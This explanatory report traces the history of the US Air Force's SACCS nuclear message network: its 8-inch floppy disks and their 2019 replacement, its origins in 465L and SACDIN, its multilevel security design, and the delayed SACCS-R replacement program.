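The Launch Control Center Block Upgrade, which followed, included four items, according to the U.S. Air Force's 2019 budget document: the floppy disk drive, the console's printer, a device called the journal memory loader, and the unit that makes breathable air if the crew is sealed in. Displays were not part of the upgrade. Development cost about $61 million over fiscal years 2018 to 2020. The plan covered all 45 operational centers and 12 trainers, as well as integration and test sites.

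The floppy drive in this list belonged to the missile console and was separate from the drives in the SACCS network. Crews used its disks to save log and diagnostic data, reload targeting files and carry files between centers. The console kept its main programs on a hard disk. Nuclear Companion, in a reply to a reader, gives the size of the floppies as 8 inches, the same as those in SACCS, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

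SACCS stopped using floppy disks in June 2019, but the consoles used them for at least another three years. The first operational installation of the Block Upgrade was on December 2, 2022, at a launch center near Dix, Nebraska, according to Post's *Minuteman III modernization effort kicks off at F.E. Warren* (2022). A flash drive replaced the floppy drive there, and 14 more centers under the same wing were due to get the same upgrade. Post describes the changes as "operationally-equivalent", meaning the new parts do the same jobs as the old ones.

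The contracted work was due to finish on July 17, 2023, according to Aviation Today's *U.S. Air Force Kicks Off Launch Control Center Block Upgrades* (2022). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman to upgrade launch control centers for Minuteman III nuclear missiles* reports a separate $7.8 million order for the launch control centers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

These parts may have to last longer than the Air Force expected when it bought them. Under the 2019 budget document, Minuteman III was to operate through 2030. By August 2026, the missile looked likely to serve well beyond that, perhaps decades past its original retirement date, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026). Until Sentinel's new launch centers are ready, crews will keep receiving their orders at consoles from the 1990s.

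## Why did 1970s computers and floppy disks last until 2019?

The 8-inch floppy disks came with the second version of SACCS, which the Air Force put into service in the later 1980s. It built that version around the Series/1, a commercial computer that IBM first sold in 1976, and kept the machines for more than 30 years, partly because of money and caution. The first version had arrived late and cost far more than planned, and the Air Force abandoned its most ambitious plan to replace it.

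### The first network, Project 465L

By 1954 Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, was losing track of its own forces. Reports reached its underground control center at Offutt faster than the staff could sort them with methods from the Second World War, according to Berger's official Air Force history, *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963* (1964). In May 1957 the command began trying out an IBM computer in the center. The computer worked, but people still relayed and posted much of the data by hand, so the center's information was still 90 minutes out of date on average and six hours at worst. The Air Force therefore had to automate the communications too, and it named the project 465L.

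The Federation of American Scientists traces the project to 1956, when General Curtis LeMay, head of the command, saw a need for better command and control. Berger, who cites the original correspondence, dates the first request to December 1954 and the formal requirement to February 1958. In September 1958, the Air Force chose the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT) to build the system.

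In November 1958 the Air Force expected the system to cost $138 million and take 33 months. By June 1963 the estimates had risen to about $370 million and 63 months. Berger blames funding limits, high subcontractor costs, growing complexity and the command's failure to say in detail what it needed. A strike also closed one of the contractor's plants for six weeks, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the command went on alert and kept the installers out of its control center. The software company greatly underestimated the programming work, and the Air Force had to drop its plan to have its own personnel take it over.

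Officials in the office of the secretary of defense doubted that 465L was worth building, since Soviet missiles could destroy it before anyone used it. Strategic Air Command replied that it would be worth the cost for peacetime training and exercises alone. In 1961 the Pentagon's research director complained that Air Force command systems "must race the enemy missiles". The Air Force then redefined 465L as a peacetime system and planned a separate one, with airborne command posts, for use after an attack.

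This history casts doubt on the Federation's statement that the 1960s network was supposed to survive an attack. The Air Force wanted to harden its main control centers, but it knew that protecting thousands of miles of communications lines would cost too much. SACDIN's designers later sought better survivability, but budget documents of the 2010s described the network as "non-survivable", a weakness that officials had recognized more than 50 years earlier.

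Accounts differ on when the first network entered service because it did so in stages. On December 14, 1963, Strategic Air Command took over four switching centers and one computer at Offutt. It began sending limited traffic while the contractor was still testing. Most sources use this 1963 date. The contractor delivered the system in March 1965, and it reached operational status on January 1, 1968.

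By then its main computer, which IBM had built specially for the project, was out of date. In 1966 a senior Pentagon civilian told a communications conference that the military had repeatedly spent so long developing its own computers that industry overtook it. In each case, including 465L, companies were already selling "a commercial off-the-shelf model with greater speed and capacity" at a lower price, according to Electronics (1966). The Air Force used a commercial computer for the next version of the network, but spent so long on the rest of the system that the market overtook it again.

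### SATIN IV and SACDIN

Strategic Air Command was planning a successor to SACCS by 1969. That year it asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to study a larger network that would connect SACCS to satellites, airborne command posts, several radio systems and the military's general data network. This plan became SATIN IV, the SAC Automated Total Information Network. In early 1977 the Department of Defense still planned to replace SACCS with SATIN IV, which was to be a completely new command and control system. ITT had won the first contract.

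The Air Force never fielded SATIN IV. It restructured the plan into SACDIN, which replaced the part of SACCS that transmitted data and some of the part that displayed it. The smaller scope suggests that the Air Force, or Congress, no longer believed in replacing everything at once. The change had happened by March 14, 1978, when the House Armed Services Committee considered shifting money within the defense budget in a session that covered SACDIN (*Full committee consideration of reprograming action on FY 78-25 P/A*, 1978).

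Even the reduced version was expensive and slow to build. The Federation of American Scientists puts the total cost at nearly $1 billion, including a later modification. Strategic Air Command had begun a program to replace the aging SACCS hardware by the mid-1970s, but technicians did not start installing equipment in the launch centers until November 1986. Strategic Air Command declared an initial operational capability on February 20, 1987, after the network had carried traffic between its headquarters and two wing command posts, at Offutt and at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. SACDIN eventually linked 135 locations. The Federation dates the update to 1988. After formally accepting the new network, the Air Force went back to calling it SACCS.

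The Series/1 was a minicomputer, smaller and cheaper than a mainframe, that IBM sold to businesses. Eight-inch floppy disks were ordinary storage for such computers in the late 1970s. But the design was already more than ten years old when SACDIN carried its first operational traffic, and by then IBM had been selling personal computers with smaller disks for over five years.

### What "53 years old" meant

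Few people outside the military knew about the disks until 2014, when the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported on them. Many people in defense already knew, according to *Air Force finally retires 8-inch floppies from missile launch control system* (Gallagher, 2019).

Two years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave the story an official source with *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016). The report covered old computer systems across the government, but the press focused on the nuclear one. Defense officials told the auditors that the technology in SACCS was at the end of its useful life. It still ran on Series/1 computers, its software was in assembly language, and replacement parts were hard to find because nobody made them any more.

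The report gave the system's age as 53 years, which many readers took to be the age of the computers. GAO had asked 12 agencies to name their three oldest systems, and the Department of Defense reported that SACCS had become operational in 1963. The figure is therefore the age of the lineage. Different parts of the system were much younger:

| What is being dated | Starting point | Age in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
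| The network's lineage | 1963 | 53 years |
| The Series/1 as a product | 1976 | 40 years |
| SACDIN equipment in launch centers | From November 1986 | Up to 30 years |
| PC terminals running Windows 98 | 1998 or later | Up to 18 years |

GAO warned in a note under its table that components could be newer than the reported age. The next Defense entry on the list, a military planning system called Compass, had a reported age of 52 years, but it ran on a 2008 version of Windows Server and was written in Java, which was first released in 1995.

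GAO added to the confusion in its summary. It wrote that several agencies had systems with components that were, in some cases, at least 50 years old, and gave the 8-inch floppy disks as an example. A footnote in the same report dates the disks to the 1970s, which would make them at most 46 years old.

The footnote also gives the capacity of an 8-inch disk as 80 kilobytes, which is probably too low for the disks in SACCS. The Air Force's operating manual from 2000 allowed one terminal to save up to 180,992 characters of messages on a menu disk. At one byte per character, that is more than twice what an 80-kilobyte disk could hold. GAO most likely used the figure for IBM's first 8-inch disks, from 1971, which held about 80 kilobytes. IBM's later 8-inch disks held about 240 kilobytes or more. The mistake makes the storage seem more primitive than it was, though it was still tiny by modern standards.

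GAO's profile lists 175 users, a number that more likely refers to sites or organizations than to people. The missile force alone had 90 officers on duty at any moment, two in each of 45 launch centers, and several shifts of crews to relieve them.

In May 2016, Pentagon spokeswoman Lieutenant Colonel Valerie Henderson told reporters that the system remained in use because it "still works". She said the Air Force planned to replace the floppy drives by the end of 2017.

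### Six years to replace the disks

The Air Force had started this work the year before *60 Minutes* drew attention to the disks. In May 2013 it awarded ITT Exelis, a company that had split off from ITT, a $6.1 million contract modification to put modern data storage into SACCS, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ITT Exelis to upgrade digital memory on U.S. Air Force bombers, weapons* (2013). (The headline is wrong about the equipment. The new storage was for the message network, not for the aircraft or weapons.)

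The money covered nine months of work, beginning in April 2013. It took the project only as far as critical design review, according to Defense Mirror's *ITT Exelis To Upgrade USAF's Digital Memory Technology*. At that review, a customer checks a detailed design before the contractor builds it. A second contract, which the company announced in December 2014, provided $10.3 million for the drives themselves. It also paid for support equipment, training and documentation, according to Washington Technology's *Exelis wins $10.3M to upgrade Air Force command and control system* (2014). The two awards totaled $16.4 million.

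Avionics Today (2014) reported that one aim of replacing the floppy disks was to reduce the chance of human error. Operators had to change and label the journal disks by hand, which gave them many chances to make mistakes. Larger storage with no disks to swap would remove most of this work.

GAO reported that, as of March 2016, officials planned to replace the floppy disks with secure digital cards, the type of memory card found in cameras. They planned to finish in the last quarter of fiscal year 2017, which ended on September 30, 2017. The Air Force completed the replacement in June 2019, about 21 months late and more than six years after design work began. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, described the new storage to Insinna only as a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", so it is unclear whether it used the cards.

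Gallagher reported that solid-state storage replaced the floppy drive of the Series/1, which suggests that the rest of the computer remained in service. His article is less reliable on the machine's history. Gallagher wrote that the Air Force installed Series/1 computers at missile sites in the 1960s and 1970s, but IBM did not sell the Series/1 until 1976, and the SACDIN equipment reached the launch centers a decade later.

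Replacing a drive is much easier than replacing the whole computer. A Series/1 program uses particular commands to read and write a floppy disk, and if a new device responds to the same commands, the program needs little or no change. The engineers probably took this approach, because it would have let them modernize the part that wore out fastest without changing the software that handled messages.

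The Department of Defense had told GAO that, by the end of September 2017, it would also modernize the desktop and portable terminals and the port expansion processors. In October 2019, Insinna could not establish whether it had done so. Rossi would confirm only that the Air Force had recently improved speed or connectivity.

### Soldering irons and old code

The Air Force repaired broken SACCS circuit boards because it had no supply of new ones. On a modern network, technicians usually replace a broken board. Insinna, who visited Offutt in 2019, described people spending hours at a microscope to replace a single copper wire threaded through a board.

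Airmen found the fault, tested the components and sent the bad ones to a repair shop, where civilian employees soldered in replacements. The Air Force hired civilians for this because an airman would have needed years of training to match them. Some of the civilians had been doing the work for more than a decade. They still checked their work against the written technical order, but Rossi said that the experienced ones could often tell what was wrong from a fault code and that their level of expertise was "very hard to replace."

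Many of the airmen belonged to a career field that the Air Force calls cyber transport and had trained to run modern networks. Senior Airman Aaron Mentch, a technician with about a year on SACCS, called training the biggest challenge, because few young people had ever seen a system like it.

The software was changing faster than the hardware. Young Air Force programmers at Offutt were rewriting old code to make it easier to maintain, mostly in the programs and screens that missile crews and other users saw. In 2019, SACCS had decades-old computers, new storage, software of mixed ages and, according to Satellite Today (2013), modernized encryption equipment.

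It was hard to keep good programmers interested in such work. The squadron sent its most promising ones on short assignments to the Air Force's newer software units, such as Kessel Run in Boston. One unit asked for a visiting airman again by name. Rossi seemed proud of this and described the squadron as "more of a training ground". The drawback is that the squadron depends on knowledge of an unusual system, and other units want the people who learn the most.

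### Why the Air Force kept putting off a full replacement

The Pentagon said that the system still worked, which was a fair description of its service. SACCS carried short texts, and orders to nuclear forces had not grown longer between 1987 and 2016. Businesses replaced their Series/1 computers as their customers, records and software grew, but the nuclear message network faced no such pressure. The squadron's officers also valued the system's age as protection against hacking. Parts, and people who knew how to fit them, became scarcer each year, but a good repair shop could hide that problem for a long time.

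Running the old network was also cheap. GAO put its funding for fiscal year 2016 at $5.6 million. At that rate, the $60 million that the Department of Defense expected to spend on a full replacement would have funded the old system for almost 11 years. The $5.6 million understates the old system's cost if it leaves out the pay of the airmen who looked after it. Even so, a budget official would have seen replacement as trading a small, predictable bill for a large, uncertain one.

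The $60 million estimate was uncertain, and it looks low given the record of earlier projects, even allowing for cheaper electronics and a network with fewer sites. The first network had cost about two and a half times its original estimate, the Air Force had dropped SATIN IV, and SACDIN had taken more than a decade and nearly $1 billion.

SACCS was tied to its old computers because its core software was written in assembly language. Assembly language consists of instructions for one kind of processor, so a program written in it typically runs only on the make of computer it was written for. A program in a more portable language can often be adapted to a new machine. To move the core of SACCS, the Air Force would have to rewrite the software or make a modern computer imitate a Series/1, and then prove that the result never lost an order or delivered a false one.

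Few companies could help maintain or replace the system. ITT had built the 1960s network, won the SATIN IV contract, and developed and installed large parts of SACDIN. Its successor, Exelis, was still supporting the system in 2013, and the Air Force awarded the 2014 storage contract without competition. Small upgrades were easier because the company already knew the equipment. A different supplier brought in for a complete replacement would have had to learn how the old network worked from a shrinking number of people who knew.

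The Air Force also could not turn the network off while it installed another. SACCS handles messages around the clock, and each relay remains responsible for a message until the next relay accepts it, so during a gradual changeover old and new relays must process each other's acknowledgements correctly. The need to stay ready also limits when technicians can work, as ITT's installers found in 1962.

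Federal budgeting made postponement even easier. GAO found that agencies spent about 75 percent of their technology budgets in fiscal year 2015 on operating and maintaining existing systems. Annual spending on development and modernization had been shrinking and was on course to be $7.3 billion lower in fiscal year 2017 than in 2010. At the time, the White House budget office had drafted but not finalized guidance that would require agencies to identify their obsolete systems and plan to replace them. Unlike many of the systems on GAO's list, SACCS already had a plan with dates.

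Each partial repair then made a full replacement less urgent. Exelis said that its new drives would let the system run without interruption until 2030. The Department of Defense also told GAO that it expected the system to last until 2030, although it expected to finish a full replacement in fiscal year 2020. Planning for ten extra years was a sensible precaution for a network that carries nuclear orders, but it also meant that the repair shop could keep the system running if the replacement was late.

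Insinna reported in October 2019, the first month of fiscal year 2020, that the floppy disks were gone. An officer at Offutt acknowledged that the Air Force was seeking a replacement for SACCS but would not say more.

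## What protected the old network from attack?

SACCS's age gave it some protection, but the Air Force did not rely on it. Between 1997 and 2000, the Air Force issued a four-volume instruction for the network, much of which deals with security, from encryption on the lines to the tape on parcels of software. The Air Force's 1997 security instruction also required each relay site to have a plan for dealing with viruses.

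The four volumes are orders, so they show what the Air Force required, not how well its units complied. The units did have reason to comply, because under the Air Force's 1998 security plan, service members who ignored the rules for classified processing committed an offense under military law.

### Encryption on every line

Each dedicated line connected two SACCS computers and carried no other traffic. According to the U.S. Air Force's 2000 operating manual, a KG-84A encryption device protected every message on these lines. Anyone who tapped a line would have recorded only scrambled data.

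This method, called link encryption, protects a message on one line at a time. When an officer at Offutt sent a message to Altus by way of Dyess, a device at Offutt scrambled it and a device at Dyess unscrambled it. The Dyess computer read the header, recorded the message in its journal and passed it to another device, which scrambled it again for the line to Altus. End-to-end encryption keeps the text scrambled until it reaches the recipient, so relays cannot read it. Because SACCS relays could read the messages they handled, their rooms and journal disks were as sensitive as the messages, which helps explain why the Air Force guarded both so closely.

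Inside each equipment cabinet, engineers kept "red" circuits, which carried readable classified data, apart from "black" circuits, which carried encrypted or unclassified data. Each group had its own section of the power supply and patch panel, the board where technicians connect and test lines. Without this separation, traces of the readable data could leak through shared wiring onto a line that left the building. Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the Air Force required a yearly inspection for these emissions.

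Operators could not easily overlook an interruption in the encryption. If someone tested the lamps on a KG-84A encryption device for more than five seconds, the network took the line out of service and printed a notice at both ends. The manual tells operators to warn the other site before a long test.

### Guarded rooms and staffed terminals

Every site had to keep its SACCS equipment in a protected area. Accountable processors required a restricted area, while terminals and smaller computers required a controlled area, which has lighter protection. Operators at the two subnet processors and managers at the base processors needed a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive parts of the nuclear war plan.

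Someone had to be near a terminal whenever it was running. The Air Force had a separate procedure for offices that closed at night. The office gave its subnet processor a list of people who could switch the terminal on or off. To start it outside working hours, one of those people called the processor's operator, who confirmed the caller's identity with the duty controller at the office's base. When someone asked to take a terminal offline, the operator first called them back at the number on file.

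Staff at Offutt also watched for security notices from across the network. If a site had a problem, the network's security manager could order an operator to cut off the site's lines, terminals or printers during the investigation.

### Numbered disks and blue tape

SACCS computers loaded their programs from floppy disks, so anyone who controlled the disks controlled the software. A single library at Offutt supplied all the disks, and sites could not use disks from anywhere else. Each disk had to have a unique four-digit number.

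The library sent disks by registered mail or United Parcel Service. It sealed the inner wrapping with blue tape that had the SACCS logo printed in red. The U.S. Air Force's 1997 instruction on managing the software describes the tape as layers of adhesive, fiber and paper. The recipient checked the logo and looked for torn fibers, layers that had separated, uneven stains and fresh glue, and called the library about anything suspicious. Sites were not allowed to use a disk from a parcel that showed signs of tampering. If the tape was intact, the recipient cut it lengthwise before throwing it away, presumably so that nobody could reuse it.

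The Air Force set a minimum stock of 4,000 journal disks for the subnet processor at Offutt, 1,000 for the one at Barksdale and 100 for each base processor. The library shipped disks unclassified, but each disk took on the classification of the first computer that used it. Sites destroyed worn-out disks themselves and sent the library only the paperwork.

The Air Force also kept close track of the code on the disks. Programmers marked each new or altered line with the control number of the project that had changed it. The squadron kept tapes of the source code for the current release and the previous two, along with a printed copy of the current operational software. It stored backup master disks at another location. With these copies, the squadron could compare a suspect program at a distant base with an approved version.

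### How the computers kept secrets apart

SACCS carried everything from unclassified reports to Top Secret orders, and many of its users had clearance for only some of it. The Air Force used software to keep the levels apart rather than build a separate network for each, which would have cost much more. Under the 1998 plan, users and operators had no active part in the separation.

Few computers of the 1970s could do this reliably. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of military computer security, describes a panel that studied the problem for the Air Force in 1972. The panel found that test teams had defeated the controls of existing systems every time they tried. It also estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely put information on a computer if some users lacked clearance for that information.

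Researchers responded with the security kernel, a small piece of software that stands between all other programs and the data. Every request to read or write has to go through it. The best-known kernel designs enforced two rules:

- **No reading up.** A user with a Secret clearance can read Secret and Confidential files but not Top Secret ones.
- **No writing down.** A program that is reading a Top Secret file cannot write to an Unclassified one. This stops a faulty or malicious program from copying secrets to a place where uncleared people can read them.

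SACDIN's designers followed the same approach. Mauro Ferdman of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research company that worked for the Air Force, outlined the design at a seminar in August 1981, and his slides are in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Fourth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1981). IBM was writing the software, which had three tiers. Application programs served the users, "trusted processes" handled input and output, and an Internal Access Control Mechanism checked every attempt by a user or program to reach stored information. This mechanism was also the computer's operating system, and the designers had to keep other software from altering it.

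The **trusted computing base** is the part of a system that enforcement of its security rules depends on. In SACDIN it would have consisted of the access control mechanism, the trusted processes and the hardware they relied on. MacKenzie and Pottinger use printing to show why the mechanism alone is not enough. A program that runs the printers has to handle messages at every security level, so it needs permission to break the rule against writing information to a lower level. The system is secure only if that program never mixes the levels. An ordinary application has no such permission, so an error in it might garble a message but should not reveal a secret.

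### What the B3 rating meant

The 1998 plan describes SACCS as "an accredited B3 multi-level secure telecommunications system". B3 is the second-highest of seven classes, running from D up to A1, in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the Department of Defense issued in 1983 and reissued as a standard in 1985. SACCS's designers had begun work before the criteria existed.

The word "accredited" in the 1998 plan may mean only that officials accepted the network as meeting B3. The Air Force defined accreditation as a responsible official's formal approval for a system to operate with a particular set of safeguards. A center at the National Security Agency evaluated computer products against the criteria and assigned them to classes, but "accredited" does not necessarily mean that the center had tested the network.

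The Air Force's rules for SACCS match B3 on most points and exceed it on two:

| Subject | B3 | A1 | Air Force rules for SACCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access checks | A protected mechanism checks every access | Same | Same, according to the 1981 design |
| Design | Formal model of the security rules, and a convincing argument that the design follows it | Formal specification and formal verification of the design | Formal specification and formal verification |
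| Code | Informal demonstration that the code matches the design | Informal demonstration that the code matches the formal specification | Comparison of the specification with the source code, and a review of changes to trusted code |
| Testing | Resistance to penetration, with no design flaws found | Same | Penetration test before each certification |
| Delivery | No special requirement | Assurance that each site receives an exact copy of the master | Master disks, sealed parcels and tamper checks |

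Formal verification, the more important of the two, means describing a design mathematically and proving that it cannot break the security rules. *Analysis of a kernel verification*, a paper on a Honeywell system called SCOMP, treats this as a requirement of class A1. The Air Force asked for it in a system of the lower B3 class. The 1998 plan does not explain why SACCS was not in class A1, but a system had to meet every requirement of that class to be placed in it.

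### Proof, review and attempted break-ins

The squadron commander appointed a network software security officer, who had to know the trusted computing base thoroughly and be familiar with verification tools. Before each certification, the officer had to formally verify the software, compare the design specifications with the source code, and run a penetration test, in which testers try to defeat the system's protections. The officer also had to review any change to trusted code before the squadron made disks for a new release.

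The network needed a complete certification every three years, or sooner if the Air Force added an external connection or a trusted process, increased what the network could do, or discovered a breach that affected its integrity. The results went to Air Force Space Command, which was then in charge of the network, and then to the Joint Staff, which decided whether the network could carry war-plan information. Once a year, the squadron also had to report every software change made to the trusted computing base.

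The organization that ran the network did much of the security assessment itself. The security officer worked for the network's commander, advised the programmers and later verified their work. But the National Security Agency also advised on security, and another Air Force agency tested for emissions and helped review the risk analysis.

The 1997 instruction calls for "formal verification of the TCB software", where TCB stands for trusted computing base. The officer had to maintain "formal top level specifications", which describe what the software should do in much less detail than the program itself. Verification probably meant proving mathematically that the specification obeyed the security rules and then having a person check the code against it, rather than proving every line of code. Checking the code must have been laborious, because the core of the software was in assembly language.

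Even a proof of the design would have been ambitious. SACCS had both a kernel and other trusted software to verify. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles tried to verify a kernel down to its assembly code and completed 35 to 40 percent of it, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. *Trusted software verification*, a case study of SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, reports that most earlier work had dealt with kernels and that people knew much less about verifying other trusted software.

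Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the 1972 study, argued that a system might survive a penetration test only because the testers lacked skill or imagination. The Air Force was right to ask for both a proof and penetration tests, because a proof covers every case in its mathematical model, including those testers might not think of, and a test can expose mistakes that the model leaves out.

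The Air Force's 1997 instruction describes the software test facility as "extremely vulnerable to security incidents" because staff used it heavily for both classified and unclassified work. The 1998 plan required separate software and separate scheduled periods for each kind of work. When classified work ended, staff had to disconnect the test equipment's cables, remove every disk and reload the machine.

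A B3 rating is good evidence that a network keeps messages secret, but weaker evidence that it protects their integrity or withstands denial of service, because the criteria were mainly about preventing disclosure to people without clearance. In a nuclear message network, a lost or false order can be far more dangerous than a leaked one. Ferdman's slides in the U.S. Department of Defense's proceedings list protection against disclosure, loss of integrity and denial of service, so the designers had all three in mind.

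Ferdman's talk is also a designer's account of a system still in development, not an independent evaluation. The Air Force's four volumes specify the tests but contain no results. These sources indicate that SACCS had a serious security design and demanding inspections, but they don't show how many flaws the inspections found.

### How isolated was it?

SACCS was isolated in the sense that it had no connection to the internet. It did have direct connections to other military systems, which the 1997 security instruction lists:

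- AUTODIN, the military's general message network
- the Air Force's weather center
- the Command Center Processing and Display System, which prepared information for command posts
- the Air Force Satellite Communications System
- the Survivable Low Frequency Communications System

The satellite and low-frequency links may have existed at only some sites. The U.S. Air Force's software instruction, issued two months earlier, places them at the sites of the Peacekeeper, a missile since retired. By 2000 the operating manual also listed connections to the Strategic War Planning System, which kept account of nuclear forces, and a hub for the Defense Message System, which was replacing AUTODIN.

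These links let SACCS users exchange messages with people on other systems, but they also made the network's security depend partly on computers the squadron did not run. The Air Force tried to manage this risk by requiring a security officer for each connected system, written agreements between the two sides, and a review of each system's accreditation. If a connected system had a security problem, officials could disconnect it.

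The original plan would have left SACCS less isolated, because nuclear messages would have shared a backbone with other military traffic. In 1981 Ferdman described SACDIN as using AUTODIN II for that backbone. AUTODIN II was to be a packet network for the whole Department of Defense, with a security kernel to keep classification levels apart. It ran two and a half years late, and MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the department canceled it in 1982 amid doubts about its cost and its ability to survive an attack. The separation that people later admired in SACCS probably owed something to that cancellation.

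The desktop terminals also introduced commercial software. They ran Windows 98, a consumer operating system with nothing like SACDIN's access control mechanism. Besides encrypted telephone lines, the U.S. Air Force's manual describes two protections for these PCs: a removable hard drive that users could lock away, and a log of any failure of the relay and the terminal to authenticate each other. The older relay computer still controlled which messages a PC could receive.

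### Software updates over the network

The Air Force could also update the software of distant SACCS computers over the network's own lines. It used these "electronic program updates" for small corrections between major releases, to avoid making and mailing new disks. Changes to the trusted computing base, the most sensitive code, still had to go out on disk, in a sealed parcel that the recipient could inspect.

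Urgent corrections also went out on disk, but these emergency releases bypassed the normal procedures for controlling software. The Air Force therefore told the squadron to use them cautiously and to limit each one to a single change where possible. The squadron then had to include the change in its next regular release.

An electronic update needed people at both ends. The control center at Offutt first announced the time, the name of the new version and an eight-character "CRC key". That term suggests a calculation for detecting transmission errors. The local operator cleared space on the menu disk and waited for a prompt. The transfer began only after the operator typed the key, and the new program did not run until Offutt told the operator to install it. The operator then compared the version name on the printout with the announced one, and called Offutt if they differed.

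## What is replacing SACCS, and how far has the work got?

In fiscal year 2016, the Air Force began a program called SACCS-R to replace the whole network. It pays for the program mainly from one line of its research budget, program element 0101316F. Up to 2019, the documents supporting each year's budget request explain the plan in some detail. For later years there are mostly budget totals, along with summaries on HigherGov, a commercial website that compiles government spending data. These summaries may be imprecise about technical details.

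### Relays first, terminals second

The U.S. Air Force set out its first plan in February 2015. It described some SACCS equipment as "no longer repairable" and expected to run out of spares. (The repair shop at Offutt was still rebuilding circuit boards in 2019, so this was probably true of only some parts.)

The plan had two phases. From late 2015 to September 2019, engineers would develop new accountable processors, the network's main relay computers. In fiscal year 2020 they would start on the equipment people use, such as terminals. The new relays would therefore have had to work with the old terminals for a time. The Air Force expected to spend only $21.2 million on research and development over the first five years.

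In the first year the U.S. Air Force moved $1.5 million of the program's $5.3 million to higher priorities. By May 2017 it had dropped the two phases and planned to replace everything together: both kinds of relay processor, the port expansion processors that connected PCs, and the terminals. It had also added a second reason for the program, to keep the network secure against modern and future threats.

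Northrop Grumman won the contract for early work to reduce technical risk. Government engineers at the Ogden Air Logistics Complex, at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, would then lead full development, with the company supporting them. ITT and its successor had worked on the old network for decades, so this arrangement would make the Air Force less dependent on one supplier's knowledge. Planned funding later shifted toward Northrop Grumman. Under the 2018 plan, Ogden would receive about six times as much as the company for the first year of full development, but under the 2019 plan they would receive almost equal amounts for fiscal year 2020, at $6.0 million and $5.8 million.

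### A Navy message system

In February 2018 the U.S. Air Force changed the design so that the Navy Automated Message Store and Forward system, or NOVA, would replace all the network's components. NOVA stores and forwards messages like the old SACCS relays, so the Air Force could adapt another service's system instead of developing its own.

The program's engineers still had to write software for a core message processor and for the users' terminals, and build an adapter for the consoles in missile launch centers. They planned to run the new system on commercial hardware, after testing whether it met the program's security needs.

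Along with the change, the Air Force raised its forecast of research and development spending for fiscal years 2019 through 2022. Its 2017 forecast was $11.3 million, and its 2018 forecast was $71.4 million. The Air Force attributed $4.2 million of the increase, all in fiscal year 2019, to a new estimate for the move to NOVA, and did not explain the rest. The earlier forecast included no money for fiscal year 2020, so it was probably unrealistic whichever design the Air Force chose.

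The new design also removes a "Message Processing Server" at Offutt. The Air Force's budget documents do not define this server, and its operating manual from 2000 uses other names for the relay computers there. If much of the network's traffic depended on one machine, removing it would make the network less vulnerable to a single failure. But the plan also includes a core message processor, so some central processing may remain. The Air Force has not published that processor's location or how many copies there will be.

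Because the program uses a Navy system, it has to keep up with the Navy's changes. According to a HigherGov summary of the U.S. Air Force's fiscal year 2024 budget request, the program planned to adapt to interface changes in the Navy Modernized Hybrid Solution. The summary does not define the term, which most likely refers to a newer Navy messaging system.

The Air Force also softened its claim about security. In 2017 it wrote that the new equipment "resolves cybersecurity issues", but from 2018 it wrote "mitigates" instead.

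### From time slots to packets

The fiscal 2024 request also included a move from time-division multiplexing (TDM) to Internet Protocol (IP), partly to replace old components with networking hardware that the Air Force can still buy and support. The budget documents from 2015 to 2019 do not mention this change, so the Air Force either added it later or had not yet made it public.

NOVA handles whole messages, while IP carries the packets that make up each message. IP does not guarantee that every packet of an order reaches the next relay, so other software has to detect any missing packet and request it again. Once the relay has the complete order, it can acknowledge receipt and take over responsibility for the order.

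The old accountability rule could still apply after the move to IP, because it covers messages, not packets. It is not public whether the new network will keep the rule in the same form, with a journal at each relay and a comeback copy for the sender.

Speed is harder to guarantee on a shared IP network than with TDM's fixed slots. A burst of routine reports can delay an order unless the routers give the order priority. Engineers have standard ways to set such priorities, but they must configure every router along the path correctly. The Air Force requires SACCS-R to meet the Joint Chiefs' performance standards for nuclear communications. Its budget documents do not give the standards' time limits, so it is unclear whether SACDIN's 15-second goal for an emergency action message still applies.

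The Air Force also planned "Cybersecurity Operations Cells" to better defend the new network. The fiscal 2024 request covered developing a cell and holding a test readiness review, at which officials decide whether a system is ready for formal testing. The cells would presumably monitor security much as staff at Offutt did on the old network, but with modern tools. Their number, location and staffing are not public.

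### Connecting launch centers, old and new

SACCS-R has to deliver messages to launch centers that the Air Force has not yet replaced. The Air Force's solution is an adapter between the new network and the HAC/RMPE, the message half of the 1990s console. The adapter presumably converts messages into a format the console can read, which would let the Air Force leave the console unchanged. It would also be one more device that must pass on every order correctly. The plans also included a new trainer for missile crews, so crews will probably notice some differences.

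The network must also connect to Sentinel, the missile system that is to replace Minuteman III. Sentinel will have new launch centers and communications. The fiscal 2024 request describes SACCS-R as a "bridge to Sentinel", by way of a project called Sentinel NC3 Terrestrial Integration. "Terrestrial" indicates that the project deals with ground links rather than satellite links. HigherGov's summary of the request also mentions a "2.0 program solution" but doesn't define it. This may be a second version of SACCS-R that works with Sentinel.

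### A schedule that kept moving

Large military programs pass through a series of formal decisions. At Milestone B, officials approve full development. At Milestone C, they approve production. Before Milestone B, engineers hold a preliminary design review, and before Milestone C a critical design review, which checks the detailed design. Full operational capability means that the Air Force has the complete system in use. The dates for SACCS-R moved in each of these budget documents:

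| Event | February 2015 plan | February 2018 plan | February 2019 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | October–December 2016 | September 2017 | May 2019 |
| Milestone B | April–June 2017 | February 2018 | June 2019 |
| Critical design review | April–June 2018 | March 2019 | June 2020 |
| Milestone C | October–December 2018 | October 2020 | June 2022 |
| Full operational capability | No date, but the second phase was to end by September 2020 | January–March 2022 | July–September 2023 |

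In February 2015 the production decision was due in less than four years, but four years later it was still more than three years away. The 2015 plan also explains why defense officials told GAO in 2016 that they would finish a full replacement in fiscal year 2020.

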